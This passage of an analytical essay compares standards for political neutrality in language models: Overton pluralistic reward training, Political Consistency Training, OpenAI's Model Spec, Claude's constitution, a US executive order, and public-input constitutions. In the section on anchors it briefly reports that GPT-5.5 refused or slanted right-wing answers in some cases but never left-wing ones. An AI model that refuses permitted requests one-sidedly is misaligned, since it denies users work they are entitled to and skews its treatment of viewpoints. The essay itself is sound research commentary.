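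The written standard in the political experiment is a one-word label, "unbiased". The training data contained no examples of unbiased answers, so the model had to rely on the meaning of the word it had already learned. If that meaning leans left or right, the label won't correct it.

### Rewarding a range of views

Another possible standard is Overton pluralism, which calls for presenting every reasonable view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* turns this standard into a reward that a program can calculate. The paper starts with a collection of social situations, each with a list of views that a language model had written and people had reviewed. It then removes near-duplicates and adds missing views, leaving at least five for each situation.

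The model first learned from 16,000 examples to list its views before summarising them. During reinforcement learning, a program matched each view in the model's answer with at most one view on the reference list. The model could earn up to 1.5 points for covering the list, 0.3 for keeping its views distinct and 0.2 for following the format.

Answers kept getting longer during training without the reward for distinct views, because a longer list has more chances to match something. Adding the reward stabilised their length.

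The researchers then used a separate model to estimate how well answers expressed the reference views. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.2 out of 100 when told to present several views. After training, it scored 46.7 without that instruction. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the instruction.

The results were weaker on political questions from another benchmark, where scores run from 0 to 1. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.258 with an instruction and 0.273 after training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved more, from 0.265 to 0.363, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.376 with only an instruction. The smaller model may mostly have learned what kinds of views the training lists contained.

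Those lists are the standard here, and the researchers acknowledge that the lists may favour the values of majority groups. If a list on low pay leaves out wage subsidies, the model gets no coverage credit for mentioning them. Every view on the list also counts equally, so the method ignores how much support each one has.

### What developers and governments ask for

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in the Model Spec. In 2024 the default behaviours listed there included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, users and developers can override most of the guidelines. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi summarises the rules and lists objectivity among those that users can change, along with a rule about presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Thezvi also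 lists a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

Under the document, ChatGPT should give an objective account to a user who asks what to do about the minimum wage, and write a speech for a user who asks for one. This combines balance within an answer with equal treatment of mirrored requests.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, which the company describes in *Claude's new constitution* as a crucial part of training. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy, which is close to the approval standard of Stray and colleagues. The company's instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, which Phan and colleagues reprint with slight changes, are more specific. If a user asks Claude to argue for a position, it should present the best case the position's defenders would make, then add opposing perspectives or disputes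 about the evidence. It should refuse only for very extreme positions, such as calls for targeted political violence. It can decline to give its own opinion on topics of ongoing debate.

The US government's standard for the AI models that federal agencies buy is an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025 as a measure against "woke AI". It contains two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. The second is ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on how agencies should apply the principles to their contracts.

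Because of the word "intentionally", the second principle mainly requires neutrality of aim. A model that picked up a left lean from its training text could satisfy it and still fail a paired-prompt test. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma but gives no equivalent example from the right, so its wording is not neutral.

Applied to the minimum wage, the four standards lead to different answers.

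| Standard | "What should we do?" | "Write me a speech for it" |
|---|---|---|
| Political Consistency Training | Evidence and a conclusion, with framing midway between the two anchors | A committed case with specific evidence |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | An objective account, unless the user asks for something else | The speech |
| Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 4.7 | A fair overview, possibly without an opinion | The best case for the rise, followed by opposing views |
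| US executive order | A truthful answer with no deliberate partisan judgement | The speech, since the user asked for it |

The standards differ most on whether an assistant should reach a conclusion. Anthropic lets Claude withhold its opinion to avoid influencing people, while Phan and colleagues reward conclusions and treat a noncommittal ending as evasion. An assistant can't fully satisfy both on a question that depends on how people weigh higher pay against lost jobs.

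When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's instructions to Claude Opus 4.7, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average hardly changed. They conclude that instructions alone don't remove hidden bias. But Helpfulness Consistency fell partly because the standards conflict, since their judge penalises substantial discussion of opposing views and Anthropic asks for some. A developer that thinks a speech should come with a rebuttal could reasonably call the same result an improvement.

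The executive order could also conflict with Political Consistency Training. A developer that trains a model towards the midpoint between two anchors has deliberately decided where the political centre is. Someone could call that an intentional ideological judgement, even though its purpose is to remove bias.

### Who writes the standard, and who interprets it

About 40 people rated InstructGPT's answers, and fewer may decide what a written standard says. *Claude's constitution* credits many contributors, including several Claude models, but Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. A small group can explain its reasons and keep a text coherent more easily than a crowd of raters can, but relying on one gives a few people's ideas of fairness a great deal of influence.

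Whoever writes the standard can also revise it. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that Anthropic doesn't say who has to approve changes. The paper accepts, however, that it is too early to make the document hard to amend.

Governments can influence a standard without writing it. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* suggests that a government rule probably prompted the work, though Anthropic doesn't say so. The article cites answers from Claude that mention the importance of traditional values and institutions. These answers are weak evidence of political pressure, because a company trying to win conservatives' trust would want them even without a government rule. Still, a company that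 sells to the government has a reason to revise its standard when the government changes.

A written standard also needs an interpreter. Anthropic's aim that people should find Claude "fair" doesn't settle how much space an answer about the minimum wage should give to job losses. In training, a judge model may have to decide this thousands of times. Models can apply the same text differently, as Claude and GPT-5 did in Anthropic's even-handedness test. Adding detail to the text doesn't remove the need for judgement. Phan and colleagues gave their judges detailed definitions of bias, but the judges' scores for the same trained model still differed quite a lot.

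### Asking the public

Developers have tried to involve more people in writing the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned widely supported statements into a constitution, which overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. They then trained one model on each constitution.

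The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The one with the public constitution showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes, but the two were similar in a test of political opinions. This is some evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable.

The selection method may help explain that. The organisers looked for statements that had support across groups of participants with different opinions, so statements that divided the groups tended to drop out. A call for balanced information can get that support, but a rule about how to weigh individual liberty against the common good is much less likely to, and many political disagreements are about how to weigh such values.

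In 2025, as part of work it calls collective alignment, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. The company reported that they largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they didn't. Participants influenced the document, but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements should lead to changes.

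Both exercises therefore required someone to choose the participants and a rule for combining their answers, as earlier sections discussed for ratings. People probably agree more easily on principles than on individual answers, partly because principles are vaguer. Supporters and opponents of a minimum wage rise can both vote for "balanced information" and then disagree about whether a particular answer is balanced.

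### Have the raters' problems come back?

Critics can object that a written standard only moves the raters' disagreements elsewhere. Political Consistency Training does involve most of the choices that arise with ratings.

| Choice when training on ratings | Equivalent in Political Consistency Training |
|---|---|
| Which prompts to use | Wikipedia's list, filtered for left and right in Western politics |
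| Which answers raters can compare | The two anchors from Gemini |
| Who the raters are | Gemini as the judge |
| How to combine ratings | The midpoint between the anchors, multiplied by substance |

The anchors matter most, because they define the centre. Suppose we could measure slant on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right). If the left anchor is at −6 and the right anchor is at +2, the midpoint is −2, and the model learns to treat a mild left slant as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model would inherit such an asymmetry.

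They therefore checked how well four models could write the anchors. GPT-5.5's left and right answers were faintly different or indistinguishable in 55.4% of pairs. It also refused to write the right-wing answer, or slanted it the other way, in 1.9% of cases, but never did so with the left-wing answer. Gemini produced usable pairs 97.6% of the time. The check is useful, but it was done by another model, and it measured whether the two anchors differed, not whether they were equally far from the centre. Phan and colleagues haven't tried anchors written by people. Left-wing and right-wing writers could each produce one, and readers from both sides could judge whether the pair was fair.

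Their test also requires someone to decide which subjects are counterparts. Its pairs include empathy and logic, systemic racism and rugged individualism, and the commentators Hasan Piker and Nick Fuentes. Someone who considers Fuentes much more extreme than Piker would expect an accurate assistant to criticise Fuentes more harshly, but the judge could count that difference as bias.

The objection that a written standard doesn't avoid political judgement is correct. But outsiders can read the standard and object to particular parts, an advantage its defenders emphasise. Phan and colleagues published their list, the judge's instructions and the reward for each score, so anyone can dispute the pairing of empathy with logic. Another team could replace the anchors, repeat the training and measure how much this changes what the model treats as balanced.

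Critics have already used companies' standards in this way. The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative advocacy group, objected to passages in Claude's constitution about fighting disinformation and being sceptical of unreliable websites, because Anthropic does little to explain how Claude identifies either. This is a specific question that Anthropic could answer, whatever one thinks of the group's politics. Critics have no such text to quote when a political lean comes from thousands of unpublished rater choices and the procedure used to fit a model to them.

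That advantage comes from publication, though, and developers can publish ratings too. PRISM and Community Alignment are public, and the Borda theorem describes the rule that standard training approximates. A developer that released its ratings, its instructions to raters and its training code would let outsiders test how a different mix of raters would change the result. That developer would be more open than one that published its principles but kept its judge models and training data secret.

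Readers of a published standard also need to know whether the company follows it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a public framework for how models should behave, but a framework doesn't show how a model was trained. In *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to the document and promises to be open about the differences, for example in its published reports on its models. An objection published with *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* is that releasing a full text means little unless the company commits to keep doing so, since it could later switch to a secret version without telling anyone. The objection also covers models that a company uses only internally, which could follow different rules.

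Outsiders can use a paired-prompt test to check some of a company's promises, such as equally good speeches for both sides. To check whether the company also trained the assistant to frame other topics differently, they need access to the judge's instructions and the training data.
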